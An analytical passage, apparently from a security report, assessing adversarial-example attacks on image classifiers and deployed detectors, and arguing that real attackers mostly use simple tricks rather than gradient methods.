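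The results for random images are weaker evidence than they look. The 95% interval for the difference between 36.4% and 49.0% is about −1 to 26 points, and at 4 levels the ordinary iterative attack did slightly better than Fast Gradient. But for the selected images, Fast Gradient did much better at all four budgets, by margins too large to be due to chance.

Kurakin and colleagues think iterative attacks make subtler changes, which printing and photography easily destroy. In separate tests on digital images, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of iterative attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast had little effect. The network had been confidently wrong about the selected images before printing, yet iterative attacks did worse on them than on random images. This suggests that the high confidence depended on exact pixel values.

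They also showed a few printed images to a phone app that used a different network, and the app misclassified some of them. This showed that the attack can transfer through a camera, but they did not measure a success rate.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the comparison with six images, a newer phone, and both Fast Gradient and PGD. It found that distortion from printing was the main obstacle. Both attacks improved when they computed the loss from the network's predictions on photographs, and accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Six images are too few to rank the attacks. But if every step needs a new printout and photograph, using one step instead of ten would save much more time than it does on a computer.

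### Attacks on deployed systems

Real attackers may not use gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly rely on simple tactics. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

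Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a cybersecurity company's working detector of phishing websites, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. They looked more closely at a small part of the rest. NIST, which gives the number of uncertain pages as 4,600, reports that 100 were adversarial examples that phishers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

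This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss any gradient attack that made the detector accept a page with high confidence. Small changes to pixels would also be hard to spot by eye. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues say in their conference slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

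The other real cases in NIST's taxonomy also involve simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. US prosecutors said a man later used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

NIST also lists demonstrations in which researchers evaded commercial malware and email filters. In one, they trained a substitute for the email filter of the security company Proofpoint and used what they learned to evade the real one, so substitutes can work against a commercial product. These demonstrations did not lead to attacks by criminals.

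Work from 2025 and 2026 has not changed this assessment. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) goes further, arguing that outsiders cannot read the gradients of network intrusion detectors or easily query them, and that many altered inputs would not be possible network traffic. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection.

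### Laboratory speed and real risk

A high failure rate in the laboratory matters most when the attacker can get a copy of the model, for example because its developer has published it. The attacker can then prepare altered inputs in private, about as fast as in the benchmark.

For other systems, the rate does not predict how many attacks will succeed. A deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also stress this difference from academic research in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Facebook's spam detection, one of the case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues, has several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attacks that rely on many queries, and few messages reach the deep learning model at the bottom. An attacker who produces hundreds of altered messages per second gains little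 if the first layer blocks them for their volume.

Computing time may be a small part of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Although the winners used the fewest queries, they were the last to submit their solution, and the third-placed team was the first.

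Researchers rarely measure this human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found only three that gave a cost in money and none that counted people's work. If each gradient takes 10 milliseconds, taking one step instead of ten on 1,000 inputs saves 90 seconds, which matters little to an attacker who has spent days finding out how the target works.
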